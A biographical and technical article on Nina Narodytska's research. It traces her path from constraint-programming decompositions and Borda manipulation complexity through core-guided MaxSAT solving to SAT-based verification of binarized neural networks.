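# Nina Narodytska: from constraint programming to formal methods for machine learning

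## Doctoral research in constraint programming, 2006–2011

Nina Narodytska is a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to search for solutions to logical and combinatorial problems or prove that none exist. She received her doctorate from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney in 2011. According to Researchr's *Nina Narodytska*, she then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Toronto and Carnegie Mellon University, and worked at Samsung Research America before joining VMware Research, now part of Broadcom. Her first papers are on constraint programming, and later ones apply related methods to elections, neural networks (which she encoded as logical clauses) and computer programs.

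### Constraints, propagation and SAT

Constraint programming is a way of solving problems such as scheduling and routing. The user states the variables, the values each may take (its domain) and the conditions the values must meet. A general solver then searches for an assignment that meets all the conditions. A global constraint is a single named condition over many variables. One of the oldest is AllDifferent, which requires every variable in a list to take a different value. It can be used, for example, to schedule activities that share a machine and must happen at different times.

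Solvers search by guessing a value and backing up when the guess fails. Between guesses they propagate, by removing values that cannot appear in any solution of a constraint. Suppose X1 and X2 can each be 1 or 2, X3 can be 1, 2 or 3, and all three must differ. X1 and X2 must take the values 1 and 2 in some order, so X3 must be 3. The algorithm that removes values is called a propagator, and a propagator for the AllDifferent constraint removes 1 and 2 from X3 at once.

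Three separate conditions could replace the global constraint: X1 ≠ X2, X1 ≠ X3 and X2 ≠ X3. X1 ≠ X3 alone allows X3 to be 1 if X1 is 2, and 2 if X1 is 1. Neither of the other two conditions rules out any value on its own either, so the solver removes nothing until it guesses a value for some variable. Walsh uses almost the same example in *Exploiting Constraints*, a survey of this line of work.

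SAT is the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a logical formula, and a SAT solver is a program that decides it. The formula is usually a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is an "or" of literals (variables or their negations). The solver's basic inference is unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last must be true, so the solver sets it and repeats the process until nothing new follows.

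To give a constraint problem to a SAT solver, one creates a true/false variable for each statement of the form "Xi = j". Removing the value j from the domain of Xi then means setting that variable to false. In the example above, every clause still has at least two open literals, so unit propagation stops at the same point as the pairwise conditions did. The translation is still attractive because SAT solvers have strong methods for learning from dead ends, and nobody has to program a new propagator for each solver.

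### The doctorate in Sydney

Narodytska did her doctoral work at UNSW and at National ICT Australia (NICTA), a government-funded research institute. Her DeepAI profile lists her as a student there from 2006 to 2011. *UNSW researcher is the first Australian to be featured on AI's 10*, an article in the trade magazine PACE Today, names UNSW professor Toby Walsh as her supervisor. Her Researchr biography lists no degree before the doctorate.

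Her collaboration with Walsh was in print by August 2006, when *Proceedings of the ECAI 2006 Workshop on Configuration* (Sinz and Haag, 2006) included a first version of their paper on product configuration. The fuller version, *Constraint and Variable Ordering Heuristics for Compiling Configuration Problems* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2006), followed at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2007. A customer who picks options for a car needs to know, after each choice, which options remain. A program can answer quickly if it has already compiled all valid configurations into a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each path from the root to the node marked "true" represents valid configurations. Building the diagram is difficult because, as the program adds constraints one at a time, the diagram can grow far beyond its final size and exhaust the memory.

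Narodytska and Walsh looked at which variables share constraints in benchmarks from the car industry. They found a tree of clusters, most of them with a few central variables and many peripheral ones; a cluster might describe the engine. They built three heuristics on this structure:

- add the constraints around one central variable before moving to the next, bringing in as few new variables as possible;
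- place the variables of a cluster side by side in the diagram, the central ones first;
- keep strongly connected clusters together when the software later reorders the variables.

On one Mercedes benchmark, construction took 1,432 seconds with the constraints in random order, 231 seconds in their original order, 48 seconds with the first heuristic and 4.5 seconds with all three. Construction was infeasible for several larger benchmarks without variable reordering or the heuristics. The gains were specific to the structure. On general SAT benchmarks the same heuristics consistently performed badly, and on one of the largest car problems keeping clusters together made construction about three to four times slower.

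From 2007 her work moved to global constraints. Her page in the dblp bibliography lists her thesis, *Reformulation of global constraints* (UNSW, 2011), and sixteen conference papers up to that year. Walsh co-wrote fifteen of the papers, George Katsirelos, also at NICTA, ten, Claude-Guy Quimper of Montréal six, and Christian Bessiere of the French research centre CNRS in Montpellier five. A few of the last papers concern voting rules, which became a main subject after the doctorate. Most of the others deal with when simple clauses can replace a special-purpose propagator without any loss of inference.

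### What clauses can and cannot replace

Researchers already had a replacement for some constraints. One example is the table constraint, which lists the permitted combinations of values. Say X1 and X2 can each be *a* or *b*, and the permitted pairs are (*a*, *a*), (*b*, *b*) and (*a*, *b*). In 2007 Fahiem Bacchus showed how to write such a table as clauses with one auxiliary variable per permitted pair. A pair's variable can be true only if both its values are available, and a value can stay only if some pair containing it is still possible. If the solver removes *a* from X1, unit propagation sets the variables for the first and third pairs to false, since both pairs need X1 = *a*. The value *a* for X2 occurs only in the first pair, so unit propagation removes it too, just as a dedicated propagator would.

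In *Circuit Complexity and Decompositions of Global Constraints* (2009), Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues characterised the propagators that have a compact translation of this kind. They define a propagator as a polynomial-time function from domains to domains that removes only values no solution uses. Running it a second time removes nothing more, and it is monotone, meaning that smaller input domains never give larger output domains. It enforces domain consistency if every value it leaves belongs to some solution. A decomposition is a set of clauses, with at most polynomially many auxiliary variables, on which unit propagation removes exactly the values that the propagator removes.

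Their theorem states that a propagator has a decomposition of polynomial size if and only if a monotone Boolean circuit of polynomial size computes it. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit, and a monotone circuit has only AND and OR gates. Here each input bit stands for one value of one variable and is 1 while that value is available. The output is 0 when the circuit detects that no solution remains. This test is enough to recover the whole propagator by fixing Xi to j, running the test, and removing j from Xi's available values if the output is 0.

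The proof is constructive in both directions. The translation from circuit to clauses gives each gate its own variable. For an AND gate *g* with inputs *p* and *q*, the relevant clauses are "not *g*, or *p*" and "not *g*, or *q*"; for an OR gate, the relevant clause is "not *g*, or *p*, or *q*". When enough inputs become false, unit propagation makes the gates above them false, up to the output. This can fail if the circuit contains a NOT gate. For example, the circuit "(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or not *q*)" always has the same value as *p*, but if *p* is false and *q* is unassigned, unit propagation cannot determine the output, because it would have to consider both values of *q*.

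In the other direction, Bessiere and colleagues showed how to rewrite any decomposition of the yes/no test so that each clause has exactly one negated variable. Unit propagation then only spreads the value "false". One layer of gates can simulate one round of propagation, and the whole process needs no more layers than there are auxiliary variables. The layers also prevent a loop when two auxiliary variables depend on each other.

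No polynomial-size set of clauses lets unit propagation enforce domain consistency on AllDifferent. The constraint can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every variable and every value, and a line between each variable and each value it can take. A solution is a set of lines that includes one for each variable and never uses a value twice, which graph theorists call a matching. In 1994 Jean-Charles Régin used this fact to build a fast propagator that enforces domain consistency. The limit on clauses follows from Alexander Razborov's 1985 proof that monotone circuits need more than polynomial size to decide whether such a graph has a perfect matching, one that covers every dot.

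*The Complexity of Reasoning with Global Constraints* (2009) includes a lemma about constraints for which domain consistency is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. No decomposition that a solver can process in polynomial time achieves domain consistency on these constraints, unless P equals NP. The lemma does not apply to AllDifferent, because Régin's propagator runs in polynomial time. The circuit theorem shows that unit propagation cannot efficiently imitate every polynomial-time propagator, and it needs no unproven assumption. Bessiere and colleagues called the AllDifferent result itself unsurprising. The equivalence is more useful, because it turns any lower bound on monotone circuits into a limit on decompositions. They left a similar limit for richer arithmetic constraints as a conjecture.

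### AllDifferent by intervals

The impossibility result concerns full domain consistency. *Decompositions of All Different, Global Cardinality and Related Constraints* (Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper at the same conference, showed that decompositions can achieve two somewhat weaker forms of propagation, bound consistency and range consistency. Bound consistency checks only the smallest and largest values of each domain, while range consistency checks every value. When looking for a supporting solution, both treat the other domains as if they had no gaps.

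The method rests on Hall intervals. If an interval of *m* values contains the whole domains of *m* variables, those variables will use it up and no other variable can enter it. For each variable Xi and interval [*l*, *u*], the decomposition has a 0/1 variable A(*i*, *l*, *u*) that equals 1 exactly when Xi lies in the interval. One inequality per interval then limits the crowding:

A(1, *l*, *u*) + A(2, *l*, *u*) + … + A(*n*, *l*, *u*) ≤ *u* − *l* + 1

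In the opening example, X1 and X2 must both lie in [1, 2], so their terms for that interval are both 1. Since the sum cannot exceed 2, the term for X3 must be 0, which leaves X3 = 3. With *n* variables and *d* values, this reasoning achieves range consistency in O(*nd*³) time down a whole branch of the search, and a variant achieves bound consistency in O(*nd*²).

The weaker forms can miss deductions when a variable's possible values have gaps. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 must all differ. If X1 and X2 can each be 1 or 3 and X3 can be 1, 2 or 3, then X3 must be 2. Interval reasoning treats 1-or-3 as the full range from 1 to 3, so it removes nothing. But it has only about *d*² intervals to check, whereas the number of arbitrary sets of values grows exponentially.

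The experiments used MiniSat+, a solver for 0/1 variables and linear inequalities, with a limit of 600 seconds. One test was the pigeonhole problem of placing *n* pigeons in *n* − 1 holes with no more than one per hole, which is impossible. With 11 pigeons, the pairwise encoding needed 998,927 backtracks and 29.3 seconds, while the encoding with intervals of up to nine values needed 10 backtracks and 0.1 seconds. The interval encoding finished in 33.5 seconds with 21 pigeons, but the pairwise encoding failed with 15.

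Results on a graph-labelling problem were less consistent. At size 10, intervals of up to five values cut the time from 118.3 seconds to 2.1. At size 11, the pairwise encoding took 5.4 seconds and intervals of up to nine values took 92.7, apparently because the extra variables led the solver to make worse guesses. Bessiere and colleagues concluded that small intervals may be the best general choice.

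The same construction extends to the global cardinality constraint, which sets a minimum and maximum number of uses for each value. Because the rest of the solver can see the auxiliary variables, several constraints can also share them, which allows inferences that no single constraint would allow alone. Walsh notes two drawbacks: a decomposition tends to take as much space as the propagator takes time, and its best case is usually no faster than its worst because it has to be built to cover every possible inference.

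### Grammar constraints for staff rosters

The problem of reformulation also arises in staff rostering. Rules determine which sequences of work, breaks and rest are legal, and a grammar is a natural way to write them down. *Reformulating Global Grammar Constraints* (Katsirelos, Narodytska and Walsh, 2009) uses benchmarks in which a day has 96 slots of 15 minutes. A part-time shift is two stretches of work with a break between them and lasts 13 to 24 slots. A full-time shift is two of these work-break-work blocks with a one-hour lunch between them and lasts 30 to 38 slots. Each activity needs a given number of people at each time, and the solver has to meet that demand with the fewest working slots.

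The Grammar constraint accepts a sequence if a context-free grammar generates it. For a sequence of length *n*, its propagator takes time proportional to *n*³ times the size of the grammar. The Regular constraint accepts a sequence if it is accepted by a finite automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads symbols one by one. Its propagator takes time proportional only to *n* times the number of transitions. Automata cannot replace context-free grammars in general, but they can when the sequence length is fixed, as it is in a roster. The automaton may be exponentially larger than the grammar, as it is for sequences whose second half mirrors the first.

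The conversion starts with the table of all derivations that the Grammar propagator already builds. Katsirelos and colleagues turn this table into a grammar without cycles, then into an automaton with a stack, and finally into an ordinary automaton with one state for each possible stack content. They can compute the number of states in polynomial time beforehand to check whether the conversion is worth doing.

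They proved that minimising the automaton after fixing the string length and removing values that the problem data rule out can give an exponentially smaller automaton than minimising first. In one of their examples, a string of length *k* must contain the symbol *k* mod *n*. The general automaton has to track every symbol seen so far, which takes on the order of *n*2ⁿ states. Once the length is fixed at *n*, only the symbol 0 matters and 2*n* states are enough.

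They ran 17 roster problems, each in 11 versions with the clauses in different orders, with a limit of one hour. The table gives the median time in seconds to prove a roster optimal on five of the harder problems. A deterministic automaton has one possible next state for each symbol, and a nondeterministic one may have several.

| Activities, workers | Grammar | Deterministic automaton | Nondeterministic automaton |
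|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | 530 | 94 | 39 |
| 2, 4 | 739 | 823 | 308 |
| 2, 5 | 1,167 | 383 | 74 |
| 2, 3 | 1,873 | 629 | 160 |
| 2, 6 | none solved | 3,489 (1 of 11 solved) | 2,342 (9 of 11 solved) |

The nondeterministic automaton was the fastest of the three on nearly every problem that any of them solved, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Two problems went unsolved with all three encodings, and on one of those, with 11 workers, the original grammar found a slightly better roster than either automaton. The conversion also helped Gecode, a conventional constraint solver. With the automaton, Gecode explored about 80 million branches in the hour on one problem, compared with 24,000 with the grammar, but it still proved optimality on only two of the 17 problems.

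## Voting, MaxSAT and research posts, 2011–2017

After her doctorate, Narodytska stayed at NICTA in Sydney until 2013, according to her DeepAI profile. The profile also lists Toronto from 2013 to 2014, Carnegie Mellon from 2014 to 2017, and Samsung without dates. The affiliations on her papers fit the Sydney and Toronto entries. The date of her move to Samsung is less clear. She published a study of image classifiers with Shiva Kasiviswanathan, a Samsung researcher, in December 2016, when the profile still lists her at Carnegie Mellon. She may have held both posts at once, or the profile's end date for Carnegie Mellon may be too late.

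In 2013 the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems put Narodytska on its list of ten promising AI researchers who had finished their doctorates in the previous five years. The list appears every two years. Senior researchers nominate candidates, a committee votes on a shortlist, and the editorial boards make the final choice. Zeng (2013) introduced the winners in *AI's 10 to Watch* and placed her under "Optimization, Social Choice, and Game Theory". Her biography there includes an Outstanding Paper Award from the 2011 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but does not name the paper.

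### Manipulating a Borda election

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, and a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite implies that most voting rules are open to this. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that computational complexity might offer some protection, because finding a dishonest vote that works may take too long.

Under the Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, each voter ranks all *m* candidates. A candidate gets *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, down to 0 for last place. The candidate with the most points wins. Slovenia uses the rule in parliamentary elections, and the Eurovision Song Contest uses a similar one.

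A single manipulator who knows everyone else's votes can easily decide how to vote, by ranking the favourite first and the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores. Two or more manipulators have to coordinate their votes. By 2010 researchers had settled the complexity of this problem for almost every common voting rule except Borda. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011), which Narodytska wrote with Davies, Katsirelos and Walsh, proved that Borda manipulation is NP-hard even for two manipulators.

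The proof starts from a number puzzle, Permutation Sum, which other researchers had shown to be NP-complete. Given *n* numbers that add to *n*(*n* + 1), the task is to find two orderings of 1 to *n* that add, position by position, to those numbers. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the orderings 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 are a solution. Davies and colleagues showed how to turn any such puzzle into an election that two manipulators can swing exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

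The table shows the election for 3, 4 and 5. The election has six candidates, so each ballot assigns the scores 0 to 5. Ties go to the manipulators' favourite.

| Candidate | Lead over the favourite before the two votes | First manipulator's vote | Second manipulator's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | – | 5 | 5 |
| Leader | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Rival 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
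| Spare | 0 or less | 4 | 4 |

Both manipulators must rank the favourite first, which gives it 10 points, just enough to catch the leader. Both must therefore give the leader 0. The rivals can gain at most 3, 4 and 5 points, or 12 in total, without overtaking the favourite. Each manipulator still has the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to hand out, which makes 20 points between them, so the spare candidate must take at least 8 and gets both 4s. The remaining scores of 1, 2 and 3 from each manipulator must then give the rivals exactly 3, 4 and 5 points, and finding a way to do that is the original puzzle.

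Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same theorem from the same puzzle. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014), the journal version of the work, compares the two proofs. The proof by Davies and colleagues needs only one spare candidate, but the number of honest voters grows with the number of candidates. The proof by Betzler and colleagues needs many spare candidates but only three honest voters, so it shows that the problem remains hard even with very few voters.

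### Why hardness gives little protection

The same 2011 paper includes evidence that the theorem matters little in practice. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had already analysed a simple method called Reverse, which applies the single-manipulator method to add one dishonest ballot at a time until the manipulators' favourite wins. They proved that Reverse uses at most one more manipulator than the minimum, so the NP-hard part of the problem is deciding whether one fewer would be enough.

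Davies and colleagues tried to close that gap of one. They proved that the manipulators can first decide which scores each candidate should receive in total, then decide which manipulator gives each score. As long as every score appears once per manipulator and every candidate receives one score per manipulator, a fast matching algorithm can always sort the scores into valid ballots. The task then resembles packing objects into bins, where each rival's bin holds as many points as that rival can receive without beating the favourite.

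They proposed two packing methods. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the candidate with the lowest current total. Average Fit divides each rival's remaining room by the number of scores it has yet to receive, then gives the largest score that fits to the rival with the largest average.

They tested the methods on random elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters. In one set, all rankings were equally likely and voters chose independently. In the other, voters tended to agree, with a 50% chance that the second vote copied the first. The table gives the share of elections in which each method found the smallest possible coalition.

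| Method | Independent votes (32,502 elections) | Correlated votes (31,529 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | 99.7% |

The figures come from artificial elections and leave out 178 for which an exact solver could not find the optimum within an hour, which may be the hardest ones. Even so, Average Fit never did worse than Reverse on the elections in the table, so in the rare cases where it missed the optimum, it used at most one extra manipulator.

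NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some elections, but these may be rare. In the elections built for the proof, the manipulators' scores must use up exactly the points that rivals can receive without beating the preferred candidate. Most random elections presumably leave some slack, so a greedy method can make a poor choice and still succeed. The theorem also assumes that the manipulators know all the other votes. Researchers usually defend this by arguing that uncertainty would only make the computation harder.

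Other voting rules may resist manipulation better. In *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011) studied two rules that use Borda scores to eliminate candidates in rounds. Nanson's rule removes everyone below the average score, and Baldwin's removes the candidate with the lowest score. Both always elect the candidate who would beat every other head-to-head, if there is one, which Borda does not guarantee. The University of Melbourne used such rules between 1926 and 1982.

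Narodytska and colleagues proved that both rules are NP-hard to manipulate, even for a single voter. A manipulator has to plan the order in which candidates drop out, because each elimination changes the scores of those who remain. But elimination does not always make manipulation harder. With three candidates and weighted votes, manipulation by a coalition is NP-hard under Borda but has a fast algorithm under Nanson's rule. In experiments, the heuristics that worked well on Borda were much less effective on both elimination rules.

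### The 2014 MaxSAT algorithm

In Toronto, Narodytska worked on MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT, with Fahiem Bacchus, whose encoding of table constraints had been a starting point for her doctoral research. A MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which must be satisfied, and weighted soft clauses, which may be violated. The solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and minimises the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. In a timetable, for example, a hard clause might stop a teacher from being in two rooms at once, and a soft clause might express a preference for mornings.

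Core-guided solvers reduce this to a series of yes/no questions for a SAT solver. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied. At least one soft clause in the core must fail, which gives a lower bound on the cost. The core-guided solver then relaxes the formula to allow that one failure and runs the SAT solver again.

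The solvers differ mainly in how they relax the formula. In the original method, which Fu and Malik published in 2006, the solver adds a new variable to every soft clause in the core. Setting that variable to true allows the original clause to be violated, and a new constraint requires exactly one of the variables added for each core to be true. A clause that appears in many cores gets many such variables, so the solver may waste time on different assignments that relax the same set of clauses.

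Narodytska and Bacchus (2014), in *Maximum Satisfiability Using Core-Guided MAXSAT Resolution*, replaced the excuses with a rewriting rule. When all soft clauses have weight 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Ask the SAT solver to satisfy all the clauses. If it succeeds, the cost counted so far is the optimum.
2. If it fails, take the core it returns and add 1 to the cost.
3. Replace the *k* soft clauses in the core with *k* − 1 new ones that count any further failures, and return to step 1.

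Suppose the core contains three soft clauses, A, B and C. The algorithm replaces them with two new soft conditions, "A, or both B and C" and "B or C". It also introduces auxiliary variables so that it can write these conditions as clauses. The new cost matches the old one in every case:

| Original clauses that fail | Cost already counted | "A, or both B and C" | "B or C" | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
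| Any one | 1 | holds | holds | 1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 | fails | holds | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | holds | fails | 2 |
| All three | 1 | fails | fails | 3 |

A worked example in the paper has five variables, a hard constraint that at most one of them is true, and five soft clauses, each satisfied when a different variable is true. The SAT solver first finds that *x*1 and *x*2 conflict, so the lower bound on violated soft clauses rises to 1 and the soft clause "*x*1 or *x*2" replaces both. This clause conflicts with *x*3, so the bound rises to 2 and "*x*1 or *x*2 or *x*3" replaces them. After two more conflicts the bound is 4, and the only remaining soft clause is satisfied if at least one of the five variables is true. The solver can satisfy it, so 4 is the optimum.

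The rewriting uses MaxSAT resolution, a rule Larrosa and Heras introduced in 2005. Ordinary resolution combines "*x* or *A*" with "not *x*, or *B*" to derive "*A* or *B*". This is valid for SAT, but it does not preserve the number of violated clauses. MaxSAT resolution removes the two original clauses and adds "compensation" clauses so that the total cost stays the same under every assignment. Earlier solvers rarely used the rule on industrial problems because the compensation clauses can multiply quickly. Narodytska and Bacchus used a restricted form that produces one compensation clause per step.

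Large cores were still a difficulty because each new soft clause refers to all the clauses after it in the core, so the new clauses take up space proportional to the square of the core's size. Narodytska and Bacchus noticed that these lists of later clauses overlap. The statement "some clause after the third fails" is equivalent to "the fourth fails, or some clause after the fourth does". If each auxiliary variable is defined using the next one, the space grows only in proportion to the core's size.

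When weights differ, the algorithm finds the smallest weight *w* in the core and splits each heavier clause into a copy with weight *w* and a copy with the remainder. It processes the copies with weight *w* as before and raises the cost by *w*.

Narodytska and Bacchus ran their solver, Eva, on all the industrial problems from the 2013 MaxSAT Evaluation, the field's annual competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Eva solved 887 problems with the compressed encoding and 821 without it, while the best competing solver, wpm2, solved 761. (The 887 comes from the paper's tables. The text gives 877, but the lead of 126 over wpm2 that it reports fits only 887.) Compression helped most in one family of problems with cores of thousands of clauses, raising the number solved from 14 to 36.

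The authors ran these tests themselves, on slower machines than the competition's. Eva had the best results on 16 of the 27 problem families, but on one family of routing-style "multiple path" problems it solved 32 and wpm2 solved 47.

### Correction sets, cores and weights

Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft Research soon added the algorithm to Z3, Microsoft's widely used solver for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories. In the source file *maxsres.cpp*, dated July 2014, he credits the method to "Nina and Bacchus" (Bjørner, 2014). The algorithm became Z3's default MaxSAT method, and Microsoft's *maxcore.cpp* (2014), a successor to that file, lists it with several newer ones.

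The July 2014 file also contains a counterpart method that learns from solutions. Suppose the current solution violates only the soft clauses A, B and C. Any better solution must satisfy at least one of them, so the solver adds "A or B or C" as a hard clause. It then replaces the three soft clauses with "A and B" and "C, and either A or B", which again preserves the cost. The set of violated clauses is called a correction set because removing it makes the formula satisfiable. If the new hard clause leaves the formula with no solution, the best solution found so far is optimal.

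In *Maximum Satisfiability Using Cores and Correction Sets* (2015), Bjørner and Narodytska built a solver that uses a core or a correction set at each step. They argued that the two have complementary strengths, and reported that the combination beat the leading solvers for weighted problems on benchmarks from the 2014 evaluation. In *Core-Guided Minimal Correction Set and Core Enumeration* (2018), Narodytska, Bjørner and colleagues moved from finding one optimum to listing minimal cores and correction sets.

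A core-guided solver rewrites the formula as it runs, so its later cores contain clauses that the user never wrote. In a more theoretical paper, *Cores in Core Based MaxSat Algorithms*, Bacchus and Narodytska (2014) showed that each of these later cores corresponds to a union of cores of the original formula.

This result helps connect core-guided solvers with a rival family based on hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one soft clause from every core found so far. If the cores are {A, B} and {B, C}, then giving up B alone hits both. These solvers leave the original formula unchanged. They collect cores, find the hitting set with the lowest total weight, and check whether the remaining clauses can all be satisfied. If they can, that weight is the optimum.

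Narodytska and Bjørner (2022) proved in *Analysis of Core-Guided MaxSat Using Cores and Correction Sets* that the minimal cores of the original formula that a core-guided solver uncovers also have a minimum hitting set with the optimal cost. The two kinds of solver therefore gather similar information, even though only the core-guided one rewrites the formula.

In *Analyzing Reformulation Performance in Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving*, Schidler and Szeider say the 2014 and 2022 analyses provide much of the available framework for understanding modern core-guided solvers, but include no experiments. They ran their own, with more than 600,000 solver runs, to test how the form of the rewriting affects speed. *Unifying SAT-Based Approaches to Maximum Satisfiability Solving* also cites both analyses, but describes the link as proven for one classic variant of core-guided search. Researchers still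 poorly understand why one type of solver outperforms another on some problems and does worse on others.

Many of the best core-guided solvers now use a different algorithm, OLL, which dates from 2012. For a core of three clauses, OLL also creates two new soft conditions, but they count failures directly ("fewer than two fail" and "fewer than three fail"). In the 2014 method, which condition a second failure violates depends on the order of A, B and C. Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres (2026), in *Revisiting SAT-Based Solvers*, showed that the 2014 rule can reproduce a full count only if the SAT solver happens to return the right cores one after another. They also compared three ways of encoding the new conditions as clauses, and the one from the 2014 paper was not the fastest. Their own solver is nevertheless based on closely related rewriting rules.

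MaxSAT solvers have also been improved through their handling of clause weights. Berg and Järvisalo (2017), in *Weight-Aware Core Extraction in SAT-Based MaxSAT Solving*, proposed postponing the rewriting of the formula until the solver finds no more cores. For each core, their solver subtracts the smallest weight in the core from each of its clauses, then looks for further cores among the clauses that still have weight left. Narodytska returned to the subject in September 2026 with "Weight-Aware Transformations for MaxSAT", written with Jesse Looney, Bjørner and Haoze Wu. The paper appears in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026).

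### Image classifiers at Samsung

At Samsung Research America, Narodytska turned to neural networks. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (December 2016), she and Kasiviswanathan studied how easily small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found that altering a small fraction of the pixels was often enough. Many existing methods for finding such changes relied on access to the network's internal workings, but the paper showed that simple search methods could find them by observing only the network's outputs.

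The experiments could reveal failures, but finding none did not prove that an image was safe from every small change. Proving this requires reasoning about all the permitted changes at once, a problem she took up at VMware using logical solvers.

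## VMware Research: verifying and explaining neural networks, 2017–2022

Narodytska moved to VMware Research in Palo Alto, California, in 2017 or early 2018. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the 2018 AAAI conference, lists her new affiliation. The manuscript dates from September 2017, but the revision that names VMware cites work from October, so the month of her move is uncertain. She wrote the paper with Walsh, Kasiviswanathan (by then at Amazon) and two VMware colleagues, Leonid Ryzhyk and Mooly Sagiv.

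She had written papers with Ryzhyk since 2014, according to dblp, mainly on games in which a controller must reach its goal whatever its environment does. She began publishing with Sagiv in 2017. Much of her work with one or both of them at VMware concerns computer systems: checking untrusted extensions to the Linux kernel, generating code that manages clusters of machines, and sorting network packets with binary decision diagrams, the structure from her first paper with Walsh.

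### A binarized network as a formula

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. To settle the Samsung study's question of whether any small change to an image can fool a classifier, it needs an exact description of the network that a solver can process. Narodytska and her co-authors chose binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are only +1 or −1. Engineers use these networks, which need little memory and computation, on phones and embedded devices.

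For example, a neuron with three inputs, each +1 or −1, and the weights +1, −1 and +1 outputs +1 (it "fires") when x1 − x2 + x3 is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Three conditions each add 1 to the sum if they hold and subtract 1 if they don't: x1 is +1, x2 is −1, and x3 is +1. If *k* of them hold, the sum is *k* − (3 − *k*), or 2*k* − 3, which is at least 0 only when *k* is 2 or 3. So the neuron fires exactly when at least two of the conditions hold.

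The same step works for any neuron. If a neuron has *m* inputs and their sum must reach a threshold *C*, at least (*m* + *C*)/2 conditions, rounded up, must hold. Real networks also rescale the sum with learned constants before taking its sign, but this only moves the threshold or reverses the direction of the test.

To write "at least two of three" as clauses, Narodytska and colleagues used a known encoding called a sequential counter. It has a true/false variable r(*i*, *j*) that is true when at least *j* of the first *i* conditions hold. That happens if the first *i* − 1 conditions already supplied *j*, or if they supplied *j* − 1 and condition *i* holds too. In the example:

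r(3, 2) = r(2, 2), or both "x3 is +1" and r(2, 1)

The neuron's output equals r(3, 2). Joining such clauses for all the neurons gives a formula whose solutions are exactly the network's possible input-output pairs. The last layer scores each label and outputs the one with the highest score, so its clauses compare scores in pairs.

A robustness query adds two requirements: no pixel may change by more than ε grey levels, and the label must be wrong. Any solution the SAT solver finds is an altered image that the network misclassifies. If the formula has no solution, no such image exists. The encoding can also be used to check whether two networks always give the same output, for example a network and its compressed version.

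Narodytska and her coauthors described this as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently published another while the paper was under review.

The formulas are large, so the paper also proposed splitting the network after its first block of layers. One solver call finds a permitted change to the image and the activations it produces in the first block. A second call checks whether those activations can lead to a wrong label. If they cannot, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which identifies a few activations that are enough to rule out a wrong label. The search then excludes every image that produces those activations, rather than one image at a time.

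### Results on handwritten digits

The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two harder variants with rotated digits or photographic backgrounds. Each network had one layer of 200 neurons, three of 100 and an output layer. Accuracy was 95.7% on the plain digits, 71% on the rotated ones and 70% on those with backgrounds. Two extra layers first turned each grey pixel into +1 or −1. This shrinks the search because a small change in brightness matters only if it flips a pixel's value.

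For each collection, the authors picked 200 images that the network classified correctly and allowed 300 seconds per image. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The table gives the number of images for which each method either found a harmful change or proved that there was none, and the average time for those images. The baseline was an integer-programming solver, which works with linear inequalities over whole numbers.

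| Images | ε | Integer programming | SAT | SAT with split network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 130 (31.5 s) | 180 (77.3 s) | 171 (34.1 s) |
| Plain | 5 | 165 (29.1 s) | 191 (79.5 s) | 188 (36.3 s) |
| Rotated | 1 | 125 (10.9 s) | 179 (57.4 s) | 197 (13.5 s) |
| Rotated | 5 | 170 (11.3 s) | 196 (62.7 s) | 198 (13.7 s) |
| Background | 1 | 143 (40.8 s) | 191 (18.3 s) | 191 (12.8 s) |
| Background | 5 | 70 (53.8 s) | 104 (48.8 s) | 116 (47.4 s) |

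The times exclude images on which a method timed out, which makes integer programming look faster than it is. On the background images at ε = 1, the split search proved 138 images robust, found harmful changes for 53 and timed out on 9. At ε = 5, it proved only 4 robust, found harmful changes for 112 and timed out on 84. A larger ε allows an attacker more possible changes, but the solver must also rule out far more cases when no attack exists.

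### Training networks that suit the solver

*In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines why these formulas are so hard. Hongce Zhang, a doctoral student at Princeton, did most of the work as an intern at VMware.

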